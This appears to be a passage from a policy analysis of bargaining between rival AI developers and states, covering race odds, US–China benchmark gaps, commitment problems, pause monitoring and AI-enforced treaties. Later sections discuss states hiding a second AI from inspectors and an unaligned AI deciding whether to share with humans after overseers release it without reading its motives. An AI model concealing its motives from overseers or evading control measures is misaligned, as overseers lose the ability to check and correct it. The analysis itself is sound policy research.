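Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology iterates on an existing one, and low when success requires searching through many ideas. Openness is probably dangerous for close rivals if developers can reach decisive AI mainly by adding computing power to known methods, but it looks safer if they still need an unpredictable breakthrough.

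Exaggeration can be dangerous too. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping to discourage the United States from competing. The US Air Force already believed it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build more missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But accurate information about a close race can also make a rival speed up. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that Soviet engineers were ahead, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme.

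This danger matters mainly if talks reveal capabilities and then fail. Under the proportional rule, even a proposed division can reveal them, because each side's share is based on its odds of winning. If a mediator who has seen both sides' secrets proposes a 52–48 division, both learn that they are almost level, which is the most dangerous thing to learn in a decisive race. The mediator could reveal less by choosing from a short list of divisions, such as 50–50, 65–35 and 80–20, but the shares would then match the odds less closely.

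### Letting events settle the argument

Parties that can't agree on the odds could bet on their disagreement. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider two principals (people, companies or states) who jointly own an AI system and choose its policy in advance. They show that an efficient agreement between the principals usually includes such a bet. Critch wanted to make joint ownership attractive enough that nations would prefer it to racing.

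If the principals have the same beliefs, the system can maximise a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights, as Harsanyi proved. If their beliefs differ, fixed weights can leave both principals with less than they could have had, by their own estimates. A policy is efficient, leaving no room for a Pareto improvement, if at every step it chooses the action that maximises

*w*₁ × P₁(*o*) × E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂ × P₂(*o*) × E₂[*U*₂]

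Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the starting weights. P₁(*o*) is the probability the first principal's original beliefs gave to everything the system has since observed, given the actions it took. E₁[*U*₁] is that principal's expected utility under its own beliefs. The weights therefore shift towards the principal who made better predictions.

Critch and Russell illustrate this with a cake. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, and each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. If they agree to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects a utility of 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

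The same approach could work for the two developers who each expect to win with 70% probability. Suppose they plan a test that compares their methods on equal computing power, and each is 70% sure that its own will do better. Each starts with a weight of 0.5. If the first developer's method wins, its weight becomes 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and its rival's becomes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, a ratio of 70 to 30. With logarithmic utility, the best division gives each party a share proportional to its weight, so the first developer gets 7,000 units and the second gets 3,000. Before the test, each values this contract at about 5,429 units, compared with 5,000 for an even split.

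A bet can make a deal possible even between the risk-neutral developers, though no fixed division would satisfy both. If the winner of the test gets the whole prize, each developer values the contract at 7,000 units, the same amount it expects from racing. Both would prefer the contract if racing carried any cost or danger.

Overconfident parties find these terms attractive and tend to regret them. Suppose one developer is 90% sure that its method will win the test, while the other thinks the chances are even. Under the update rule, the confident developer gets 64% of the prize if its method wins and 17% if it loses. It values this at 5,617 units, so it will happily sign. If the other developer is right about the odds, though, the confident one will get only about 40% on average. After ten such tests with five wins each, it would be left with less than 1%. (This assumes that it expected a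 90% chance in every test whatever happened in the others. A party whose beliefs allowed for being wrong about its method would lose much less.)

The theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In a negotiation, however, a party could misstate its beliefs. In the example with two developers who are each 70% sure, one that pretended to be only 55% sure would get 65% of the prize if its method won and 39% if it lost. By its true beliefs, that contract is worth 5,565 units, compared with 5,429 if it had been honest. This developer gains by hiding its confidence, unlike Fearon's governments, which gain by exaggerating theirs.

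Betting on a test, or on some event that neither side controls, is safer than betting on the race itself, because a contract that gives a larger share to the winner would give both sides a new reason to rush. Critch and Russell add that the principals must remain willing to uphold the contract after their bets have been settled, which would be hard for a party that has just lost most of its share.

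### Measuring the gap between American and Chinese developers

Benchmark results are the most widely used evidence of who is ahead. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. On that index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar lag in cybersecurity for the Chinese model GLM-5.3, the best downloadable model in that field. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the gap could grow to as much as nine months.

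Other figures make the race look almost level. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports about 3%, the lowest on record. According to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), the Stanford figure compares scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. A percentage difference means little here because the scale has no natural zero. By the usual formula for such scores, a 39-point difference means people prefer the American model about 56% of the time, which measures popularity in conversation rather than the ability to win a race.

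The choice of tests can change the measured gap between models severalfold. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, revised its index so that 60% came from tests with private questions or answers. The best model's lead over the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from 3 points to 12. Private tests are probably a better guide, because developers can't prepare for them as easily. Developers can also choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that an earlier version, Kimi K3, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Kimi's developer reported.

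Computing power is harder to disguise and is a better guide to future progress. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. If the odds of winning matched this ratio, the United States would have a 94% chance. The shares of 75% and 15% mentioned earlier would give 83%. The gap between companies can also be large. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

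But judging by computing power alone would overstate the present lead. Heffernan cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that a sixteenfold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover roughly half of that through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped distillation and closed gaps in export controls, though as a party to the race it has a stake in this estimate. The two sides might also disagree about the disagreement point itself, since the leader may want to count the advantage it could gain from stricter controls, while the laggard will want to use the current odds.

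Other common indicators are worse. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that American perceptions of China's strength depend heavily on talent, electricity and data. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn the extra power into useful computing. Prominent researchers have returned to China, yet of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. A leader that doesn't know how large a lead it needs will probably struggle to judge what its lead is worth in a negotiation.

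Outside evaluators could settle some of these disputes. Heffernan mentions a joint American and British assessment that found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models in cybersecurity. China would have little reason to accept a verdict from the United States and one of its allies, so a deal would need an evaluator that both sides trust. That evaluator would also have to see unreleased models, so the parties would again face the problem of proving their strength without giving it away. A party could show the evaluator a secret in return for a larger share if the secret turns out to be as valuable as claimed, but the rival would learn from the request that there was something to look for.

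### From a lead in months to a chance of winning

To convert any of these measurements into a win probability, the parties also need to know how unpredictable the rest of the race is. Suppose each side's finishing date follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the two dates vary independently. The table shows the leader's chance of finishing first for different leads and levels of uncertainty, measured by the standard deviation of each side's date.

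| Standard deviation of each finishing date | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 6.5 months | Lead of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| 6 months | 68% | 78% | 86% |
| 12 months | 59% | 65% | 70% |
| 24 months | 55% | 58% | 60% |

Uncertainty about the finish matters more than the measured lead. Two governments could agree that the gap is 6.5 months and still disagree sharply about the odds. Suppose the leader expects a predictable finish and puts its own chance of winning at 94%, while the laggard expects surprises and puts the leader's chance at 58%, leaving itself 42%. If each claims a share equal to its own estimated chance of winning, the claims add up to 136%. They could still make a deal with logarithmic utility, but not with square-root utility. Better benchmarks wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how the technology will develop.

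The parties could ask a panel of forecasters directly for each side's chance of winning if there is no deal, and use the average. Nobody could check the panel's answer in time, because the race happens only once and a deal would prevent the situation the forecast describes. But the parties could choose forecasters by their record on related questions, such as which side would lead a benchmark in six months. A betting market would be harder to trust. If each percentage point in the market price moved 1% of the prize from one side to the other, both governments would have a strong incentive to spend heavily on moving the price.

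## Why the winner might not pay

Most of the deals described so far rely on the winner handing over a share after it has won, when nobody may be able to make it pay. Suppose in Forethought's model a leader with an 80% chance of winning promises the laggard 20% of the 10,000 units if the laggard stops racing. If the laggard stops and the leader wins, the leader keeps 8,000 units if it pays and 10,000 if it doesn't. Paying makes sense only if the leader would lose more than 2,000 units by breaking its promise, and a laggard with only one unit left can't inflict that loss.

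The laggard can foresee this before it signs. Stopping would leave it with 1 unit, but it values racing at about 6, so it races. The leader is also worse off, because it values the race at only 1,585 units and would have kept 8,000 under a deal both sides could trust.

The general argument has four steps:

1. When the parties sign, each could still lose, so each has a reason to make concessions.
2. The race makes one of them dominant.
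3. The dominant party can keep everything without suffering for it, so it gains by breaking the deal.
4. The other party foresees this from the start. It gives the promise little weight and races, or attacks, while it still can.

This is a commitment problem: a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. Nobody has to be dishonest. In Fearon's version, the two states understand each other's motives perfectly and both want to avoid a fight. (Some decision theories imply that a winner should pay even when nobody can make it.)

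The second step is the easiest to dispute because it repeats the winner-takes-all premise. A loser that kept its nuclear weapons could still punish a winner that refused to pay. But *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives a more than 50% chance that a country which builds superintelligence alone will gain a decisive strategic advantage. By definition, other countries could not hold a country with that advantage to its earlier treaties.

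The fourth step could involve violence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that rivals may take extreme preventive action against the United States if its AI development seems threatening enough. They suggest that the United States could try to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. This assurance has the same commitment problem, but it is probably easier to believe than a promise of 20%, because the winner gives up much less by letting a rival survive.

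### When power shifts too fast

Fearon models a bargain that a rising state and a declining state repeat every period. The rising state proposes how to divide that period's benefits, which are worth 1, and the declining state accepts or fights. The winner of a war controls all later benefits. Let *p*₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war now, *p*₂ its higher chance from the next period on, *c* the declining state's cost of fighting, and δ the value of a benefit next period relative to the same benefit now. The declining state fights immediately if

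δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

Suppose an AI leader has an 80% chance of winning a confrontation this year and a 95% chance from next year on. Each year's benefits are worth 1 and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so all present and future benefits are worth 10. The laggard would lose 0.4 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting now therefore gives it 20% of 10, minus 0.4, or 1.6. If it waits, the leader will demand 99% of the benefits every year from then on, because the laggard would rather accept 1% than fight at such poor odds. Even if the leader handed over all of this year's benefits, waiting would be worth only 1.09 to the laggard, so it fights. Fearon points out that a declining state in this position fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than a later attack.

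Powell (2006) gives a more general condition, in which bargaining breaks down if power shifts by more in one period than the surplus from avoiding a fight. If both sides are very patient, a fight destroys a fraction *d* of the benefits, and the leader's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, the deal is certain to fail when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

If fighting destroys 10% of the benefits, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough to break a deal. A leader that goes from an 80% chance of winning to certainty gains 20 points, so a deal can survive only if fighting would destroy at least a sixth of the benefits. In this model, the loser keeps something because the winner would rather concede a little than lose part of the benefits in another fight. But a winner with a decisive advantage might be able to take the rest with almost no loss, and then the loser can't count on even a small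 concession.

An indivisible prize raises the same problem. The two sides could toss a weighted coin for it, but Powell compares this to arbitration, which is of little use if the losing side can ignore the ruling.

### Growing in step

One remedy is to prevent either side from becoming dominant. Forethought suggests that major powers could agree to grow in proportion to each other and retaliate against any side that grows too fast. Suppose benefits worth 1 arrive each year and the leader gets 0.8. If the leader cheats, it takes everything for one year, but retaliation then leaves it with 0.7 a year. It gains 0.2 once and loses 0.1 in every later year, so a reasonably patient leader complies.

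The calculation changes if cheating once might give the leader permanent control of everything. Let *q* be the chance that it does. Even a perfectly patient leader will cheat if *q* + 0.7(1 − *q*) is more than 0.8, which happens when *q* is more than one third. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to keep meeting doesn't deter either of them, because whoever is shot can't retaliate.

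Each side must therefore be able to observe the other's resources and capabilities early enough to respond. American and Soviet arms treaties relied on satellites and on-site inspections for this. The two countries also limited their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, so that both stayed vulnerable and neither could gain much by cheating. Each AI rival could similarly give the other a way to disable its systems. Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual veto, in which AI chips need regular licences to operate and each bloc can switch off much of the other's computing power by withholding them. They don't expect anyone to use the veto often, but it would give the laggard leverage to make the leader slow down or share technology.

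Threatening sabotage is a cruder way for the laggard to hold a veto. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the claim that great powers will stop a rival from racing to artificial superintelligence (ASI) with cyberattacks on its data centres or physical strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure. The threat needs no treaty, but it works only while the laggard can still carry it out.

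The main weakness of growing in step is that either side could cheat in secret. Satellites can show roughly how large a data centre is, but not which algorithms it runs. If one side secretly develops what it needs to break away, the other may not discover the breach until it is too late to retaliate.

### Renegotiating in stages

A deal could instead cover a short period and leave the rest for later, as the Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years. Powell's condition suggests keeping each period short enough that power can't shift by more than the surplus before the next negotiation. Both sides would need to observe whether the other complied and how strong each had become, since their strength determines the new terms.

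Stages have the same two drawbacks as expiry dates: the laggard's share falls if its odds of winning fall, and both sides may race before each renegotiation. The danger of such a race is greatest when the last few months could decide who is ahead. Antarctica was a much easier case because no signatory could expect to gain control of the continent by working harder in the treaty's 29th year. Stages are probably more useful for the details of an AI deal, such as which resources count towards a share, than for the shares themselves.

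### AI systems that enforce the terms against their own side

A government could give up some of its freedom to cheat. Forethought suggests putting AI systems in charge of retaliation, so that they would respond to a breach even when retaliating no longer served their own side. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system for nuclear retaliation worked similarly, but an AI system could match its response to the size of the breach. Both governments could also install systems that could damage their own side if it broke the deal.

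In Fearon's model, a declining state would not need to fight now if it could commit to fighting later instead of accepting worse terms. But automatic retaliation is of little use to a laggard that has lost the means to retaliate. Binding the winner is more important, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests building a superintelligence that would refuse to help its host country disempower others.

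The difficulty is showing the other side that such a system will act as promised. The chip processors that Aarne and Petrie propose could enforce a set of rules directly. Every major bloc would have to sign any change to the rules, and each version would expire after perhaps three months, so that nobody could keep running an old one. Inspectors would take apart a random sample of new chips. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised chips.

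Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think that an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable than one with built-in rules. If one side secretly finds a way around the rules, it can use its chips freely while its rival's are still locked. Under a verification agreement, the rival can start racing as soon as it detects the breach. The inequality described earlier for joining a treaty also applies to leaving one, with the win probability replaced by the chance of winning after being first to break the agreement. With the same values as before, that chance has to stay below 74% for the agreement to hold. Built-in rules can push it above that level by preventing the honest side from responding.

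Any version of this remedy would fail if a state hid a second AI. It could let inspectors examine an AI that faithfully enforces the treaty while the state trained another elsewhere.

### A joint enforcer, or a gradual merger

Forethought also considers an impartial military force that the United States and China would build together, controlled by AI systems bound to enforce the deal. In the past, a force strong enough to enforce such a deal would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture. But Forethought thinks jointly designed AI could in principle resist tampering and be easy for both sides to check.

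Both sides would also have to confirm that the enforcer was still stronger than either of them. In Forethought's model, the winner's resources grow from 10 units to 10,000, and a force that could defeat a country with 10 would be far too weak to defeat one with 10,000. The enforcer would therefore need a steady share of the growth. A party that secretly withheld its contribution might outgrow the enforcer before anyone noticed, and the enforcer could then no longer make it keep the agreement.

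The parties could also make themselves harder to separate. Early members of the European Union gradually merged their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies, partly to make war between them less likely. The joint AI lab described earlier would do the same with the technology in the race. Each side would need to verify that the other had not kept a duplicate of anything they merged, such as a second research team. A country that hosted most of the joint data centres could also seize them. The biggest obstacle may be time, since European integration took decades and an AI race could be over in a few years.

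Forethought is unsure whether any of these mechanisms would work but is more hopeful than not, partly because the parties could combine several. It also worries that the most promising ones might seem too strange to the people who would have to approve them.

### Paying in advance

A laggard that receives its share before the race ends only needs to check that it got what it was promised. But the leader doesn't yet own most of what it wants to share. In Forethought's model, each country has 10 units today, so the leader can't hand over 2,000. Powell (2004) attributes bargaining breakdowns to this combination of limited resources, non-binding promises and rapid change.

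The leader could hand over 6 or 7 units early, and the laggard values its chance of winning at only about 6. But if the leader won, it could take the payment back. In the model, the loser falls from 10 units to 1 because the winner takes nearly everything, presumably including any recent payment. An early payment protects the laggard only if the winner can't recover it, either because the laggard has already used it up or because it helps the laggard defend itself.

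Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to give away some sources of its new strength. In the classical European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let others gain some too, which reduced the incentive to attack them. But as with transfers of technology, the recipient may use the concession to demand more. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, largely because it feared Stalin would use them to press for further concessions. The refusal led to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. The leader in an AI race might refuse to hand over chips for the same reason Finland refused to give up the islands.

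### How long a pause can hold

Whether the winner will pay becomes a question only once someone is winning. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI progress until it can continue safely. Gan (2026) asks in *Agreements Have a Clock* how long two rivals could sustain a pause, and finds that growing computing power makes a pause harder to enforce over time.

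In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind the leader. It gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source disappears as the gap closes. So if the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. If both agree to pause but the follower cheats, the leader has to discover this and restart within those 12 months to stay ahead.

The window for detecting cheating shrinks even if both sides comply. The capability gap stays the same, but computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and progresses faster. If the follower started cheating after a year, it could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. A monitoring system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

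Gan then asks when both countries would want to enter. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while its rival advances. Monitoring produces an average of *m* findings a month when someone cheats. If a cheat needs *w* months to succeed, it gets away with it with probability *e*^(−*mw*). If it is caught, its rival restarts and both get 1.0. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

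*m* ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0))/*w* ≈ 0.383/*w*

Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. A country will enter only if 2.5 − 27*m* is at least 1.0, so *m* can't exceed about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed | Each country's payoff after monitoring costs | Better than racing? |
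|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls below the required length after 18.9 months. Enough monitoring would still deter cheating after that, but neither country would pay for it. Gan's work partly tests a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a five-year pause between the United States and China, more than three times as long as 18.9 months.

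The date depends heavily on the terms:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would enter |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

Gan treats the growth of computing power as given, but a treaty could limit it. Aarne and Petrie suggest a cap on each side's total data-centre capacity. Inspectors could check this by tracking the chip supply, without special hardware. In Gan's model, a cap that both sides kept to would stop the window from shrinking.

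In this model, monitoring can also deter cheating without preventing most of it. At the start of the pause, the minimum level of monitoring catches only 32% of cheats in time, which is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. A government worried about its survival would probably want to catch far more.

Unequal odds make a pause harder to sustain. In the main example, each country gets half of the control over the future, whether they cooperate or race. If the leader gets 55%, the last date falls to month 10.8, and if it gets 60%, to month 2.9. The follower has less to gain from cooperating, so it is more tempted to cheat. With an 80–20 split, an agreement needs a window of about 22 months under Gan's formulas, but the follower's window is only 12 months to begin with, so no agreement is possible at the baseline cost of monitoring.

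The 80–20 case has another problem, which cheaper monitoring can't solve. The follower's threat to restart the race if it catches the leader cheating is credible only if it would rather race than give up. With Gan's payoffs, that requires the follower to expect more than a third of the control from racing. A follower with a 20% chance of winning would give up, and the leader knows this. Offering the follower a larger share under the agreement wouldn't help, because the threat depends on what the follower expects from racing.

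A follower is therefore easier to hold to an agreement when its stakes are nearly equal to the leader's, but harder when its technology is. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for an agreement at the baseline cost. Gan doesn't link the technological gap to the shares, but the proportional rule does, so a lead long enough to allow time to catch a breach tends to leave the follower a small share.

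Gan's dates aren't forecasts, because the payoffs are illustrative and the model treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, even though in the main scenario a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause would still finish first, at month 39.6. The dates also depend on how dangerous a race is assumed to be. If a race carries the 80% chance of catastrophe that the scenario implies, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Cooperation is then possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race survivable. Even a pause that holds only postpones the question of whether the winner will pay until development resumes.

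### Promises that bind somebody else

The people who sign a deal may not be the ones who have to honour it. Powell lists "the inability of one Congress to bind another" among the reasons why parties can't commit to future divisions. The United States signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under one president and withdrew 30 years later under another. If each new administration has a 90% chance of honouring an AI deal, the chance that five in a row will do so is 59%.

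A government that expects to lose power can try to protect a policy from its opponents, for example by giving it to an agency they can't easily control. Powell treats this as another inefficient result of the commitment problem. Similar protection could still help a laggard, because a single hostile president would find it harder to default if withholding a payment needed the consent of a legislature, a court and an independent agency.

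Advanced AI could weaken these safeguards. Aarne and Petrie observe that if a country's military consists largely of AI systems, then in practice whoever controls those systems controls the country. That might be a small group rather than the government that signed the deal, and a group that had just ignored its country's constitution would be unlikely to respect a foreign debt.

Companies can go to court, but a promise to share future winnings is hard to enforce. According to Forethought, most common-law systems generally don't let people assign income they expect from a contract that doesn't exist yet, and an escrow account can't hold wealth that nobody has earned. Investors who buy into the leader late in the race will pay a price based on its expected profits, and they may also press the board to challenge an old promise to give away a fifth of those profits. Shares in the leader that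 the laggard already owns are safer than a promise because the leader doesn't have to decide to honour them, though a government could still seize the company or tax away its profits.

### What share to demand when payment is uncertain

How much a possible default matters depends on what the laggard gives up. If both sides keep racing and only promise that the winner will pay, a default leaves the loser no worse off than it would have been without the deal, so the laggard can sign even if it thinks payment is unlikely. Forethought similarly argues that both parties can accept some chance of a deal failing if it is attractive enough. But a deal that lets both sides keep racing does nothing to make the race safer.

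If the laggard has to stop racing and the leader then defaults, the laggard has given up its chance of winning without getting its promised share. Suppose the laggard's chance was 20% and the leader is certain to win once the laggard stops. Suppose also that a default leaves the laggard with 1 of 10,000 units in the logarithmic model, or nothing in the square-root model. The table shows the smallest promised share that the laggard would prefer to racing, and the promised share it would value as much as a guaranteed 20%.

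| Chance of default | Better than racing, logarithmic | Worth a guaranteed 20%, logarithmic | Better than racing, square root | Worth a guaranteed 20%, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| 10% | 0.08% | 47% | 5% | 25% |
| 25% | 0.12% | No share is enough | 7% | 36% |
| 50% | 0.4% | No share is enough | 16% | 80% |
| 75% | 16% | No share is enough | 64% | No share is enough |

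A very risk-averse laggard will still accept a small, unreliable promise if its only alternative is racing. But it can't easily make up for unreliability by asking for a larger share. If the chance of default is 10%, a laggard with logarithmic utility needs a promise of more than 40% to be as well off as with a guaranteed 20%, compared with about 22% under linear utility.

These figures are based on a fixed chance of default, but a larger promise gives the winner more reason to break it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of default equals the promised share, so that the winner breaks a promise of 50% half the time. A laggard with linear utility then does best by asking for 50%, which gives it 25% on average. One with logarithmic utility does best by asking for only about 12%, less than its chance of winning, because it prefers a smaller share that the winner is likely to pay.

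A small payment that the winner can't take back is worth much more to such a laggard than a bigger promise. If there is a 10% chance of default, the laggard needs a promise of about 47% of the prize to match a guaranteed 20%. If it could secure 100 units, or 1% of the prize, whatever the winner did, it would need a promise of only about 28%. With square-root utility, the same protection lowers the required promise only from about 25% to 24%.

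## Bargains struck by AI systems, and between humans and AI

Logical decision theory offers one answer to the commitment problem, because it gives some winners a reason to keep their side of a bargain even after they have won. If advanced AI systems reason this way, they might be able to make bargains that governments and companies can't make today.

### Logical decision theory

Under causal decision theory, the standard account of rational choice, an agent compares the future effects of each available act. Newcomb's problem shows how logical decision theory differs. A predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1 million in a second box only if it forecasts that the player will take the second box alone. The player then takes either both boxes or just the second. Under causal decision theory, the player should take both, because the money is already in place and the first box adds $1,000.

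Under logical decision theory, the player chooses as if deciding what its decision procedure outputs everywhere, including in the predictor's forecast. It therefore takes only the second box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. By the same reasoning, two copies of one program cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because both make the same choice.

The same program defects against an opponent that will cooperate regardless, so its cooperation is not kindness. Under the theory, the agent should pay only if someone else's behaviour depended on whether it would pay. The theory is unfinished, because nobody has worked out exactly what it means to suppose that a fixed procedure had a different output.

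The leader that promised 20% of 10,000 units to a laggard in exchange for not racing gains 2,000 units if it breaks the promise after winning, and under causal decision theory it should. A leader that follows logical decision theory chooses the policy that does best when the laggard forecasts that policy before deciding whether to stop. If the leader has logarithmic utility and is sure to win once the laggard stops, keeping the promise is the better policy as long as the forecast is right more than about 53% of the time. If the laggard would have stopped whatever it forecast, even this leader keeps everything.

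### A promise that the winner's AI would check

One proposal applies this theory to Alice and Bob, the heads of two rival AI companies. Both should slow down, and whoever wins should tell their AI to pursue a mixture of Alice's and Bob's values, weighted by how often each of them would have won. The weight on the loser's values also depends on the AI's estimate of how likely it was that both of them would follow this procedure.

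The proposal relies on the winner's AI being superintelligent and therefore able to see through any pretence by the loser. If Bob loses, he can't punish Alice for keeping everything. But if he wins and she is someone who would have kept everything, his AI will find that out and give her nothing. The proposal concedes that Alice has little reason to slow down if she is certain her own AI will be safe at any speed.

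Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, replied with a simple model. If Alice and Bob both speed up, the result is a disaster and both get 0. If only one speeds up, that person has an 80% chance of winning and the other has a 20% chance. If neither does, each has a 50% chance. Control of the whole future is worth 1, and the winner decides how to split it.

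If both follow the proposal, each gets 0.5. DiGiovanni first objects that other arrangements are just as stable. Alice could speed up and expect Bob to settle for 0.2, since 0.2 is better for him than the disaster that would follow if he sped up too. Bob could reason the same way about her. If each tries to show that they won't back down, both speed up and get nothing.

DiGiovanni also objects that the proposal treats slowing down and sharing as a single choice. Alice can slow down today, but she can't make her future self, or whoever else might have taken control by then, share. She can easily tell herself that she intends to share, but that doesn't prove she will. If she doubts that she would share, she should also doubt that Bob's AI would reward her for slowing down. DiGiovanni accepts that she has an incentive to make her successors more likely to share.

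A further problem with the proposal is that Bob could gain by cheating even if Alice's AI would detect it perfectly. With DiGiovanni's illustrative numbers, if Alice slows down, Bob gets 0.5 by complying but 0.8 by speeding up alone and keeping everything if he wins. Speeding up stops being worthwhile only if doing it alone carries more than a 37.5% chance of disaster. The penalty for cheating applies only if the cheater loses, and cheating makes losing less likely.

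Unequal odds can make the right weights hard to find. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with odds of 80 to 20, a laggard that races while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 20% to about 53%. Suppose neither side minds risk, and losing control of the AI is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard then races unless it gets at least 29% of the future, and the leader will give up at most 48%. Weights that match the odds give the laggard only 20%, so it races.

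A very risk-averse laggard would comply, because in Forethought's model a guaranteed 20% share has a utility of 3.3, while a 53% chance of getting everything has a utility of at most 2.1. The more general form of the proposal lets the winner's AI choose whatever weights create the best incentives, which could mean giving the laggard a larger share than its odds of winning.

### Would an unaligned AI leave humans a share?

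The same reasoning suggests that humans might get something even if they lose control of AI. *Even if we lose, we win* supposes that humans have a 10% chance of building an AI that shares their values. Otherwise they build one whose only goal is to make paperclips, a stock example of a goal unrelated to human welfare. According to the post, whichever AI they build would devote 10% of its resources to human values and 90% to paperclips.

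The two AIs never meet. The post assumes that both outcomes are real, in separate branches of the universe, and that each AI can predict the other well enough to share its resources only if the other does too. If there are 100 units of resources and utility is the square root of the units received, the deal raises humans' expected utility from 1 to a guaranteed 3.2, and the paperclip AI's from 9 to 9.5. Humans receive a share equal to their earlier chance of success, as under the proportional rule. The post puts the chance that its argument is right at only around 50%.

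A commenter objected that the trade doesn't increase the total resources devoted to human values. Humans get as much overall from a tenth of the resources in every branch as from all the resources in a tenth of the branches. The AI that shares human values has to give up 90% of what it controls to make this trade. The author replied that the trade works like insurance, which lowers expected wealth but raises expected utility. That is a reasonable answer for anyone who prefers a certain tenth to a 90% chance of extinction, but someone who values every galaxy equally gains nothing.

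The estimate of the odds is a more serious weakness, because the winner's estimate determines the payment, whatever humans believed. Humans might think they have a 10% chance, but the AI can look back at what they did and may find that people were drawn to the same flawed plans in almost every branch, leaving hardly any successful branches to trade with. The post suggests that researchers could choose between plans with a quantum random number generator, so that different branches try different ones. One commenter doubted that the alternatives would help much if the true chance was something like 10⁻²⁵.

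The AI's utility must also be concave, or it has no reason to trade. An AI trained by current methods might have a jumble of drives instead of a neat utility function, at least at first.

The AI may also follow causal decision theory. It could still benefit from changing itself to keep its promises, but only to parties whose later behaviour the change could influence. It would have no reason to honour a bargain with an AI in a branch it can't affect. A commenter expected AI systems to pick up better habits from human examples such as voting, where people often act as part of a group that thinks alike. This is possible, but it is a weak reason to expect a bargain to secure a tenth of the universe.

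Even an AI that follows logical decision theory will hand over resources in a bargain only if doing so gets it more of what it wants. Suppose its human overseers can't read its motives but think there is a 50% chance that it would hand over half the universe. They release it because an expected quarter of the universe is better than they hope to get from the next AI. They would also have released it if it had planned to hand over nothing, so it gains nothing by handing over half. It gains only if the overseers would otherwise have refused to release it.

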